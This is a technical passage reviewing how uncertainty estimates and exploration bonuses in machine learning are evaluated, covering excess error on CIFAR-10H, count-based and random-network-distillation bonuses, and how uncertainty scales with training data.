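Most image datasets have one label per image, so they don't show which images people disagree about. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Paplhám and colleagues treat the share of an image's labels that each class receives as that class's true probability, and compute the excess error on every image.

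They give an example with two images. Annotators split evenly between cat and dog on the first, and the classifier also gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its expected log loss is 0.69 nats, but no predictor could do better, so its excess error is zero. On the second image, all annotators choose cat and the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.55. The expected loss is lower, at 0.60 nats, but all of it is excess error. A good bonus should be zero on the first image and large on the second.

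To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues sort the images by its epistemic estimate, which plays the role of the bonus. They keep a share of the images (the "coverage"), starting from the lowest estimates, and compute the average excess error (the "regret") on those. Repeating this for every share gives the regret–coverage curve. Coverage here does not refer to whether a bonus covers the error. The area under the curve is small if the images with large excess errors have the highest estimates.

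The area also depends on how accurate the classifier is, so they normalise it. They subtract the area for a perfect ordering and divide by the difference between the areas for a random and a perfect ordering. A score of 0 then means a perfect ordering, and 1 means an ordering no better than chance.

Suppose four images have excess errors of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In the perfect order, the running averages are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, so the area is 0.1125. A random order has an expected average of 0.3 at every share. If a method swaps the images with errors of 0.1 and 0.2, its area is 0.125 and its score is 0.07. If it instead swaps those with errors of 0.2 and 0.9, its area is 0.171 and its score is 0.31. Misplacing a large error raises the score much more than misplacing a small one, whereas Spearman's correlation is the same for both swaps.

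### How fourteen methods scored

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, all using the ResNet-18 design and trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each. They also scored the methods on two common substitutes for measuring the error. One is detecting unfamiliar images, scored by the probability that an image from another dataset, CIFAR-100, gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a CIFAR-10 image. The other is active learning, in which the model starts with 1,000 labelled images, requests 1,000 more in each of nine rounds, and is scored by its average accuracy over the rounds.

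The table gives results for six of the methods under log loss, with their ranks among all fourteen in brackets. Evidential networks and NatPN output a distribution over the class probabilities. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through late in training, and DDU estimates how common an image's features are in the training data.

| Method | Ordering of excess error (0 is best) | Detecting CIFAR-100 images | Active-learning accuracy |
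|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.15 (1) | 0.86 (5) | 0.81 (3) |
| SWAG | 0.25 (2) | 0.82 (11) | 0.80 (4) |
| DDU | 0.44 (5) | 0.90 (2) | 0.67 (13) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 (8) | 0.90 (1) | 0.83 (1) |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.54 (10) | 0.83 (8) | 0.79 (5) |
| NatPN | 1.86 (14) | 0.26 (14) | 0.73 (11) |

The deep ensemble ranked first on both substitutes but eighth at ordering images by excess error. Most methods fell well short of a perfect ordering, and NatPN did worse than chance because it tended to give larger estimates to images with smaller errors.

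The evidential network ranked first after a normalisation that removes the size of the error. Its raw area was the worst of the fourteen, at 0.81 against 0.14 for the deep ensemble, so it made large errors but ordered them well. When Paplhám and colleagues measured the excess error with the Brier score, it dropped to thirteenth and the deep ensemble rose to fourth. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

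For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the estimate of label noise ranked inputs by excess error at least slightly better than the estimate meant to measure that error. The deep ensemble scored 0.45 with its noise estimate and 0.48 with its members' disagreement. When Paplhám and colleagues counted only wrong labels as errors, the gap was much larger (0.07 against 0.35). This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that much of the signal in an ensemble's disagreement is also available from a single network.

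One reason is that CIFAR-10H has few images on which the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The networks make their largest errors mostly on images that people also find ambiguous, and the rank correlation between the true noise and the excess error is 0.87, so a noise estimate is a decent substitute for a bonus. On the Pig dataset, with networks trained on all annotators' labels, that correlation is −0.16, and a noise estimate could easily lead an agent to the wrong images.

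The scores have two limitations. Fifty labels give only an estimate of the true probabilities, which adds about 0.01 nats to the measured excess error on an image that is ambiguous between two classes. This is small compared with the average excess error of one fully trained network, 0.34 nats. The excess error also includes anything else that makes a network's prediction worse than the best possible one, such as poor optimisation or an unsuitable design. Paplhám and colleagues do not separate these causes, but a bonus should cover all of them.

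### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different problem

The fourteen methods' ranking by excess error correlated at only 0.18 with their ranking by detection of CIFAR-100 images, and at 0.04 for more distant datasets such as street-view house numbers. With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The excess-error rankings from two random seeds correlated at 0.93, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the low correlations.

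Paplhám and colleagues show that detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting error have different ideal scores. The best detector ranks inputs by their density in the unfamiliar source divided by their density in the familiar one. This ratio does not depend on the labels, the model's predictions or the amount of training data, whereas a bonus that matches the error has to shrink as training data grows. An ideal detection score would therefore not shrink in step with the error on ordinary inputs.

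On eight further image datasets with repeated labels, from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, DDU had the best average detection score, 0.92, but its average score for ranking inputs by excess error was 0.95, close to chance. No method ranked inputs by excess error best on more than three of the eight.

In a small simulation, the same researchers built a one-dimensional problem with a fast-changing but nearly noiseless region, a region with little training data, and a very noisy region. They calculated the ideal score for each task exactly, then selected the top 20 percent of inputs by each score. The inputs selected for detection were in the region with little data, while those selected for excess error were where the fitted curve was wrong. Of the inputs selected for either task, at most 35 percent were selected for both.

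### Why choosing labels is a different problem

The correlation between the excess-error ranking and the active-learning ranking was also only 0.18. The value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions on other inputs, which an input's own error does not measure. Suppose a rare kind of image makes up 1 percent of the data and has an excess error of 1, while a common kind makes up 50 percent and has an excess error of 0.1. If one label halves the error on its own kind, labelling a rare image lowers the average error by 0.005 and labelling a common one lowers it by 0.025, but a bonus that matched excess error exactly would choose the rare image.

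Paplhám and colleagues tested this on seven of the eight further datasets by using the true excess error to choose labels, which is possible when every image in the pool already has many annotations. When the networks trained on all annotators' labels, accuracy stayed within 3 percent of the accuracy from random choices. When they trained on one label per image, accuracy was lower than with random choices in every seed on six of the seven datasets. Choosing labels by a standard uncertainty score from the same network did better than choosing them by the true excess error in 79 of 81 comparisons.

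The results were more favourable on a dataset where the task is to guess how old a face looks. When the networks trained on all annotators' votes, choosing by the true excess error beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but choosing by the method's own uncertainty estimate did even better for ten of them.

The active-learning score mostly reflects the quality of the model. Across 31 CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in how they chose labels, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with how small the model's average excess error was, but only 0.17 with how well its bonus ranked inputs by that error. Good active-learning results are therefore weak evidence that a bonus matches the error.

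In the same experiments, with randomly chosen labels, the average excess log loss fell from 2.19 nats at 2,000 labels to 0.59 at 10,000, a 3.7-fold reduction. Over the same range, the score for how well a dropout bonus ordered images by error improved from 0.75 to 0.45. Mutual information is in the same units as excess log loss, so a bonus based on it should also fall 3.7-fold. The scores depend only on the order of the images, so they cannot show whether it did.

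### Simulated data and retraining

Researchers can measure the error using human labels, but to separate its variance from its bias they need to retrain the model on many datasets from the same source. This is easy only if they can generate the data.

Simulation also avoids a weakness of the usual tests. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) gives an example in which intervals cover the right share of test outcomes even though the epistemic estimates are poor, with two methods behaving very differently where data is scarce. Such tests miss the problem mainly because label noise hides most of the effect of a small prediction error.

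The same work describes how to build a realistic simulation from a dataset of Boston house prices. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, supplies the true values, and a second forest, fitted to the squared residuals, supplies the noise variance. Researchers can then draw any number of new datasets and compare each estimate with the known true value.

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) uses such simulations to compare ordinary deep ensembles with a version that partly retrains the members on modified data, to capture the uncertainty due to the limited sample. With new ensembles trained on each of 100 simulated datasets, the retrained version gave better 80 percent confidence intervals. Its intervals also widened as the share of training spent on the modified data increased, so the size of the bonus depends partly on a setting the user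 chooses.

### How much of the error the usual estimates include

Jiménez and colleagues retrain networks on the curve whose wiggles their ensemble smoothed away. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise has a standard deviation of x², so the noise is very small on the left, where the function changes fastest. At each training-set size, they retrain ten networks on each of 20 datasets, which gives the full variance as well as the bias.

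The table covers eight uncertainty methods run on the same problem. It compares each method's bonus, calculated as the square root of its reported variance, with the deviation of its predictions from the true function, both averaged over the test inputs.

| Method | Bonus, 100 examples | Deviation, 100 examples | Bonus, 500 examples | Deviation, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
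| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Evidential regression | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

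The deep ensemble's variance was about 17 percent of the full retraining variance with 100 examples and 31 percent with 500. When Jiménez and colleagues left out the variance that comes from drawing a new dataset, the two variances were much closer, as expected because the ensemble's members share one dataset.

Laplace, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference are Bayesian approximations that estimate a distribution over the network's weights. Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave bonuses several times larger than the deviation. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the methods having difficulty learning the function, so a large bonus does not mean that they estimated the variance correctly.

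These figures give little evidence about rate, because two training sizes are too few to fit a slope. Between 100 and 500 examples, the deep ensemble's bonus fell by about a quarter and its deviation by about a third, but its reported variance at 100 examples was noisy (0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.011 across five runs). The dropout bonus barely changed while its deviation fell by more than a third. The Laplace bonus fell by two thirds while its deviation fell by about a seventh.

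The plots of individual regions are more informative. In the left part of the curve, networks trained on 500 examples still missed the true function, even though the bonus had fallen. The variance from full retraining also fell there, so even a perfect estimate of that variance would become more overconfident there as data grows.

The networks' noise estimates include the missing error, because the noise variance they learn equals the true noise variance plus the squared prediction error. At x = 0.2, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the prediction there is off by 0.5, the network should learn a noise level of about 0.50. The total uncertainty is then about right, but an exploration bonus that leaves out the noise estimate would also leave out the error. This may help explain why the noise estimates on CIFAR-10H ranked inputs by excess error so well, though that experiment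 used classifiers and this formula is for regression.

### A check on real taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues repeated the variance comparison on records of New York taxi trips, where the model predicts the logarithm of the trip's duration. They divided 1.2 million training records into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. These sets are real samples from the same source, so the method does not need a simulated ground truth.

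The average variance across all 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from different starting points. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, or 64 percent of the total, so its bonus was about 80 percent of the right size for the variance alone. The 64 percent share is within the 54 to 78 percent range that Jain and Bates found for image and text classifiers with the bootstrap. An ensemble trained on random subsamples did no better, at 0.0082.

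Some of the Bayesian methods again gave very different estimates. The Laplace approximation gave 0.0137, close to the correct total, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.1148, which makes its bonus about three times too large. An estimate that is correct on average could still be wrong for individual trips. The comparison also covers only the variance, because the true expected duration of a taxi trip is unknown.

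Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data. Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced bonuses much larger than the error, so the first recommendation is not safe for every method. As an alternative, Jiménez and colleagues discuss training a second model to predict the first one's errors on held-out data. The second model can learn about bias, because bias is part of the errors it trains on. But it can only learn where held-out data exists, so it offers no guarantee on off-support inputs.

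## Experiments that compare bonuses with known visit counts

Measuring the true error at every input takes many labels per image, a simulator or repeated retraining. In reinforcement learning, the visit count n is a reference that is easier to obtain, because an average of n outcomes with noise of standard deviation 1 has a standard error of 1/√n. A small simulated world can record n exactly for every state, even if the agent sees only images of that world. Researchers can then plot each learned bonus against 1/√n, the value it should equal.

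*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) cites proofs that this reference, a bonus of 1/√n, gives near-optimal exploration in environments small enough for a table of counts, even when outcomes are very random. According to the paper, bonuses based on prediction error have no such guarantee.

### Pseudo-counts from density models

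In a large world, an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues proposed the pseudo-count, which is calculated from a model's estimate of how probable each observation is.

Suppose an agent has made T observations and N of them were of the current state. The state's frequency is ρ = N/T before the next visit and ρ' = (N + 1)/(T + 1) after it. Solving the two equations for N gives

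N = ρ(1 − ρ')/(ρ' − ρ).

If one visit raises a state's frequency from ρ = 0.0200 to ρ' = 0.0297, then its count N is 2. For images, a density model supplies ρ and ρ', so a state the agent has never visited can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

Lobel and colleagues list three conditions for the formula to work. The model must output true probabilities, which rules out many powerful models. It must raise a state's probability after every visit, since otherwise the formula gives a negative count. It must also update exactly once per visit, so it cannot train on batches in the usual way.

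### Copying a random network

Burda and colleagues use random network distillation (RND) instead of density models. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent collects. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be small for familiar observations and large for new ones.

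In random network distillation, the target is a fixed function without noise, so static on a TV screen does not keep the bonus high. The predictor can also represent the target exactly, so there is no error from misspecification. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, and the two that remain are a lack of data, which is a reason to explore, and imperfect training, which is not.

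"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) tested its bonus on handwritten digits. The training set mixed images of zeros, which stood for often-visited states, with images of a second digit, and the proportions varied while the total size stayed fixed. The bonus is the predictor's error, and on held-out images of the second digit it fell as the number of training images of that digit rose. The test did not compare this fall with the error on any other task.

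The target has no noise, so a single observation gives its exact output at that input. How fast the prediction error then falls depends on the training. In the simplest case, the predictor stores a separate output for each state, and each visit triggers one training step that closes a fraction η of the gap between the predictor's output and the target's. After n visits, the remaining gap is (1 − η)ⁿ of the original.

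| Visits | 1/√n | Remaining gap, η = 0.1 | Remaining gap, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.00004 |

With η = 0.1, the gap is close to 1/√n at 10 visits but thousands of times smaller than 1/√n at 100 visits. A real network learns some parts of the target faster than others and also learns from similar states, so its error can follow many different curves, which still depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps per visit.

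Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total bonus rewards, to keep it on a consistent scale. This makes the method easier to tune, but it hides part of any overall decline in the bonus.

### What the proofs say about the remaining error

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) study bonuses of this kind, which come from networks trained to copy random functions drawn from a prior. They prove that the resulting estimates never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian model and converge to zero as data grows.

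For noiseless data, the first result holds because the Bayesian posterior variance at an input is the smallest expected squared error that any predictor can achieve for a function drawn from the prior. A network trained to copy such a function can match this error but not beat it. Suppose the function's values at a training input and at a query each have a prior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best prediction at the query is 0.8 times the training value, which leaves an expected squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A network that repeats the training value has an expected squared error of 0.40, and one that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

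The argument holds on average over random targets, so a single predictor may still have a small error at a new input by chance. The guarantee also applies to the uncertainty of a Bayesian model, which matches the real error only if the prior suits the task. A network that generalises poorly keeps a bonus that is too large, so the bonus can converge to zero without falling at the same rate as the error.

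In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse RND for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They prove that half the expected squared difference between predictor and target equals the variance of an infinitely large deep ensemble at every input. In this limit the difference is zero at every training input, even one that appears only once, so RND leaves out the error due to label noise, as a deep ensemble does.

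They also construct a modified target for which the differences are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior. The derivation assumes noiseless labels, though they say extending it to noisy ones is straightforward. In a small check with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks widened. The relationship at ordinary widths, where networks learn their own features, remains open.

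### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues set how fast the bonus shrinks by training their coin-flip network (CFN) on random labels. Each time the agent visits a state, the network receives a new label for it, a list of d values that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network learns by least squares, so with enough capacity and training, its output for a state is the average of all that state's labels.

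Write c₁, …, cₙ for the results of one coin over n visits, and z for their average. Then

E[z²] = (1/n²) × ΣᵢΣⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] = n/n² = 1/n.

Each of the n terms with i = j equals 1, and the others average to zero because the flips are independent. The bonus is the square root of the mean of z² over the d coins, which is about 1/√n. The table shows an example with three visits and four coins.

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
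|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Visit 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Visit 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Square | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The mean of the squares is 1/3, so the estimated count is exactly 3 and the bonus is 0.58. Other flips would have given a less accurate estimate. For example, there is a 32 percent chance that none of the four coins lands the same way all three times, which makes every square 1/9 and the estimated count 9.

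More coins reduce this scatter. Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins. Their variance formula implies that the bonus is then typically off by about 16 percent at high counts, even with perfect training. They also prove that coin flips give the least scatter of any random labels with mean 0 and variance 1.

The true expected value of a coin flip is zero at every state, so the network's entire output is prediction error. The CFN bonus therefore measures the size of that error after the network trains on labels with a noise level of 1. It should follow the error on a real task if that task has similar noise and the network generalises similarly on both.

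The linear case supports this reading. For a linear model with one coin, Lobel and colleagues show that the expected squared output at x is x'(X'X)⁻¹x, the square of the elliptical bonus with σ = 1 and no penalty, where the rows of X are the visited states. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) attach coin-flip bonuses to language models.

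### Recovering counts in gridworld and Taxi

In practice the network cannot train to convergence after every visit. If it drew its training examples uniformly from the agent's stored experience, it would train on a state with 100 visits 100 times as often as on a state with one visit. Lobel and colleagues therefore sample a state more often if its estimated count is low or if the network has rarely trained on it.

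The network also tends to give its smallest bonuses to states unlike any it has seen, which should get the largest. The average label at a well-visited state is close to zero, so the network mostly learns outputs near zero and tends to produce them for unfamiliar states too. To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add a random prior function, a frozen random network like those used in ensembles, and scale it to a mean squared output of 1. A new state then starts with a bonus of about 1, as if the agent had visited it once, and training gradually removes the effect of the prior.

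They tested how well the CFN recovers counts in a gridworld of 42 × 42 cells. The agent sees an 84 × 84 image, starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward only if it reaches the top-right corner within 150 steps. After 100,000 steps, or about 57 per cell on average, they plotted each method's bonus at the visited cells against the true 1/√n:

- The CFN's bonuses were close to the true values over the whole range.
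- PixelCNN, a density model that supplies pseudo-counts, got the scale wrong. It also gave the same bonus to cells with one visit and cells with 25, whose true bonuses are 1 and 0.2.
- RND followed the trend better than PixelCNN but scattered much more than the CFN. At high counts, its bonus fell faster than 1/√n.

Which states the agent visits can affect such a comparison, so in a second test, based on the Taxi task, the researchers used a random policy to collect all the data. The agent again saw only images. After 200,000 steps it had visited about 900 different states on a 5 × 5 grid and about 6,500 on a 10 × 10 grid, so a typical state had far more visits on the smaller grid. The CFN was again more accurate than PixelCNN and RND on both grids.

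To isolate the effect of the coin flips, the researchers kept the random prior but set every label to zero, so the network only had to learn to cancel the prior, which is essentially the RND task. States visited more than once got almost no bonus. States visited once mostly got a high bonus, but a separate cluster got a low one, and the researchers suggest that these states had already appeared in training batches. Without label noise, the bonus depended mainly on whether the network had trained on a state, so the smooth fall with visit count n came from the coin flips.

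Removing both the prior and the weighted sampling left the bonuses accurate for states with more than five visits but not for states with fewer visits. The bonuses also become less accurate when the agent stores little past experience, because often-visited states drop out of the data and later look new again. Their bonuses then rise even though their visit counts have not changed. Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million observations for Montezuma's Revenge and one million for the other tasks.

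These plots cover only states that the agent visited. For an unvisited state, 1/√n is infinite and can't serve as a reference value, and the CFN's bonus of 1 comes from the scale of the prior, not from an estimate of the error. The plots also compare different states at a single moment. They are good evidence that the bonus falls as it should from little-visited to often-visited states, but they don't show how one state's bonus changes during training.

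### Random targets that fix the rate

Other researchers have kept RND's random target networks and changed the labels so that the bonus falls at a known rate. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, point out two faults in RND. Its bonuses differ widely between equally new states before training, and after long training they barely distinguish often-visited states from rarely visited ones.

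DRND uses N frozen random networks. Each time an input occurs, a randomly chosen network supplies the label. At that input, the outputs of the N networks have mean μ and variance σ². After n visits, the ideal predictor's output f is the average of the n labels, so it has mean μ and variance σ²/n. The expected value of f² is then μ² + σ²/n, so the expected value of (f² − μ²)/σ² is exactly 1/n.

The DRND bonus combines the square root of this quantity with the squared distance between f and μ, which is more reliable for rarely visited inputs. RND is the special case of a single target network, and CFN is the case where the labels are +1 and −1.

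Yang and colleagues trained RND and DRND on 100 kinds of input, with the number of copies of each kind proportional to its index, and found that DRND's bonuses tracked the counts more closely. Over 100 random datasets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bonuses and 1/√n averaged 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND, with a spread of about 0.04 for each. The divergence compares two distributions, so it depends only on the bonuses' relative sizes and would not change if every bonus were ten times too large.

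The DRND estimate of 1/n is correct on average but can be very noisy. We can write f² − μ² as (f − μ)² + 2μ(f − μ). The second term averages to zero, but after division by σ² it has a standard deviation of 2μ/(σ√n). With μ = σ = 1 and n = 100, that is 0.2, or 20 times the true value of 0.01. Averaging over 256 independent outputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0125, which is still larger than the true value.

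*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) removes this term. Its method, RDD, draws each label from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean μ given by a frozen random network. It measures the squared distance between f and μ directly, and the expected value of that distance is σ²/n. With 256 outputs, this estimate is typically off by about 9 percent at every n. In a test with five repeatedly visited points, RDD's bonuses were closer to 1/n than DRND's, while RND gave clearly different bonuses to points with the same number of visits.

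RDD uses the squared distance as its bonus, without taking the square root. The bonus therefore falls as 1/n, like a variance, which is faster than the error of an average. The table shows each method's bonus after perfect training.

| Method | Label at each visit | Bonus after n visits |
|---|---|---|
| RND | The same output every time | 0 |
| CFN | New coin flips | about 1/√n |
| DRND, count part | Output of a randomly chosen network | about 1/√n, with more scatter |
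| RDD | New draw from a normal distribution | about σ²/n |

When training is imperfect, Fang and colleagues bound the RDD bonus by σ²/n plus the squared distance between the current predictor and the ideal one. Their derivation treats the current predictor as independent of the labels it trained on. Without that assumption, both terms must be doubled.

Despite the faster fall, RDD earned more reward than DRND on 10 of 12 games and robot tasks, tied on one and did worse on Gravitar. As with ENIAC, high reward is weak evidence that the bonus matches the error.

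### Equal counts, unequal errors

A bonus that matches the visit count matches the error only if the error depends on the number of visits alone. The error may also depend on how noisy each state is. Suppose an agent has visited two states 100 times each, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 2 in the other. The standard errors are 0.01 and 0.2, but a count-based bonus is 0.1 in both. The CFN's bonus does not reflect this difference because its coin flips are equally noisy everywhere. RDD's theory allows σ to vary by state, but in the version that Fang and colleagues tested, a random network set σ, so it was unrelated to the real noise, and a fixed σ of 1 worked better.

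If outcomes have no noise, one visit is enough to learn them, and after that even an exact 1/√n bonus is far too large. Lobel and colleagues make a similar point about their deterministic gridworld, where the CFN estimated visit counts much more accurately than RND but earned about the same reward. When they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, the CFN's advantage grew with the amount of noise. They saw the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge.

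The count also leaves out what a model learns from other states. Suppose the reward in the 42 × 42 gridworld depends only on the column, and the agent has visited every cell 25 times. A model that uses this structure has 1,050 reward samples for each column and a standard error of 0.03, while the count-based bonus is 0.2. If the model wrongly treats two different columns as one, its error can stay large no matter how high the count is.

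A pseudo-count can reflect learning that carries over from visited inputs to unvisited ones, but a count-recovery test would treat this as an error. In the linear version of the CFN, as with the elliptical bonus, 100 visits each to (1, 0) and (0, 1) leave a bonus of only 0.1 at the unvisited diagonal input, which is a pseudo-count of 100. If the target function is linear, the true count of zero is misleading, because data from the other two inputs also improve the prediction at the diagonal one. The CFN's close match to the true counts in the gridworld shows that it treated the cells as separate, which is right only for tasks where learning about one cell does little to help predict the next.

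### Errors that depend on later states

The number of visits to a state is also a poor guide to the error when the agent predicts long-term reward, because that prediction depends on the states that follow. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the error in copying a random network probably shrinks too quickly to track this error. They design a task in which the true long-term value is known exactly.

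One method starts with a frozen random network f and treats its output as the true value of each action in each state. It then constructs rewards that would produce those values. For a move from state s to s', with actions a and a' and a discount factor γ, the reward is f(s, a) − γf(s', a'). When the agent adds up the discounted rewards along its path, every term cancels except the first, so the total is f(s, a). A second network learns the value from these rewards the same way the agent learns its real values. The bonus is the largest gap between such a network and its target across a small ensemble.

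Suppose a path goes from state A to state B and ends, with γ = 0.9, f = 2 at A and f = 1 at B. The invented rewards are 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for leaving A and 1 for leaving B. If the network still predicts zero at B, it learns a value of 1.1 at A, and the error there stays at 0.9 however often the agent visits A. Once the network has learned the value at B, its prediction at A rises to 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 and the bonus disappears. The bonus at A would have disappeared much earlier if the network had copied f directly.

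*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) describes a closely related method and proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the method's expected squared error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble of value networks.

Wahab and colleagues tested their bonus in DeepSea, a grid in which an agent must choose the same direction at every step to reach the far corner. They removed all rewards and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. Their method reached every state at every grid size, including all 1,275 at size 50. A version that copied the random networks directly reached fewer, as they expected from a bonus that shrinks too early. RND did worse than both and largely stopped finding new states after about 300. One reason is that RND adds its bonus to the reward only after the agent has seen a state, so the agent has no incentive to try an action for the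 first time.

The number of states visited only indirectly measures how well the bonus fits the error. The gap between a network and its target is an exact prediction error, but only on the invented task. The invented rewards reflect randomness in where an action leads but not noise in the real reward, so the bonus can reach zero while the real values are still uncertain. The bonus always reached zero in Wahab and colleagues' experiments, though they know of no theory that guarantees this when the agent's policy keeps changing.

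## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Researchers can measure how a bonus changes with more data by training the same network on larger and larger training sets and recording its uncertainty on one fixed test set each time. If the average uncertainty is proportional to N^γ, where N is the number of training examples, then γ is the slope of uncertainty against N on a log-log plot. To test whether the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error, researchers have to compare γ with the slope of the error.

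### The 1/N rate of regular models

In a regular model, such as linear regression with enough data, different parameter settings always give different functions. For Bayesian linear regression, Rosso and colleagues show that the epistemic uncertainty at an input x, measured by entropy, approaches x'Σ⁻¹x/(2N), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and N is the number of training examples. Over inputs from the training source, x'Σ⁻¹x averages to the number of features d, so the average epistemic uncertainty is about d/(2N), or 0.005 nats with ten features and 1,000 examples.

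Singular learning theory, which covers models in which many parameter settings give the same function, provides a matching formula for the error. The expected excess error of a Bayesian predictor is about λ/N, where λ measures the model's effective complexity. In a regular model λ is d/2, so the excess error is also d/(2N) and matches the uncertainty in both size and slope. In a singular model such as a neural network, λ can be smaller, but the error still shrinks as 1/N.

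These formulas assume exact Bayesian inference and a model class that contains the truth. Rosso and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks violate the second assumption, and they have no theory that predicts the exponents of trained networks.

### Power laws for the uncertainty of trained networks

Rosso and colleagues measured the exponents for uncertainty estimates from dropout, deep ensembles of 5 and 10 networks, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior. To limit computation, they sampled only a network's first one or two layers and fixed the rest at a pretrained solution. The image classifiers were ResNets, WideResNets and vision transformers.

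The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the training images. For the dropout ResNets, each point is an average over ten runs with different subsets and starting weights. The experiments on ImageNet-32, which has about 1.2 million small images, used nine subsets for the dropout ResNets and four for the sampling method. In most of these set-ups, the average epistemic uncertainty lay close to a falling straight line on the log-log plot. The same was true on CIFAR-10 test images corrupted with noise or blur.

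The exponents differed between set-ups, and Rosso and colleagues write that they "vary unpredictably with design choices". A user therefore cannot assume the classical slope of −1, or that an exponent measured on one network applies to another. As with other variance-like measures, halving the slope gives the slope of the bonus.

A straight line through four points on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law when the largest training set is only four times the smallest. For example, if the true uncertainty is 0.5 + 0.5/k, where k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 is the size of each subset relative to the smallest, it levels off at 0.5. But a power law with an exponent of −0.34 fits all four values to within about 3 percent. At 80 times the smallest subset, the fitted law gives 0.22 and the true value is 0.51.

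A small experiment by Rosso and colleagues covers a much wider range of training set sizes, from 100 to 1 million points. The task, called "two moons", is to predict which of two interlocking half-circles a point belongs to. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on 12 training sets, with four random seeds, and sampled its weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The epistemic uncertainty followed a power law over the whole range, and a line fitted to training sets of up to a few thousand points predicted the uncertainty at a million well. The aleatoric uncertainty levelled off, as expected, so the total uncertainty departed from its power law. With only two inputs, a small network and a good sampler, this set-up is much closer to the assumptions of the classical theory than an image classifier is.

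They also trained a small, two-layer version of the language model GPT-2 to add numbers modulo 97, so that 50 + 60 gives 13. The training sets contained between 5 and 90 percent of the possible sums. With dropout, 10,000 passes through the data and three random seeds, the uncertainty again followed a power law, apart from a slight rise at the largest training set size. The pattern was clear only after very long training. On this kind of task, networks can memorise the training sums long before they get unseen ones right, so the error may not decline smoothly even when the uncertainty does.

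### What changes the exponent

The choice of optimizer can make uncertainty rise with more data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. When Rosso and colleagues combined it with dropout on CIFAR-10, the epistemic uncertainty of their ResNets rose as the training set grew. They suggest that SAM steers training towards broad regions of low loss that contain more varied functions. The extra data almost certainly reduced the networks' error, so the uncertainty bonus and the error moved in opposite directions.

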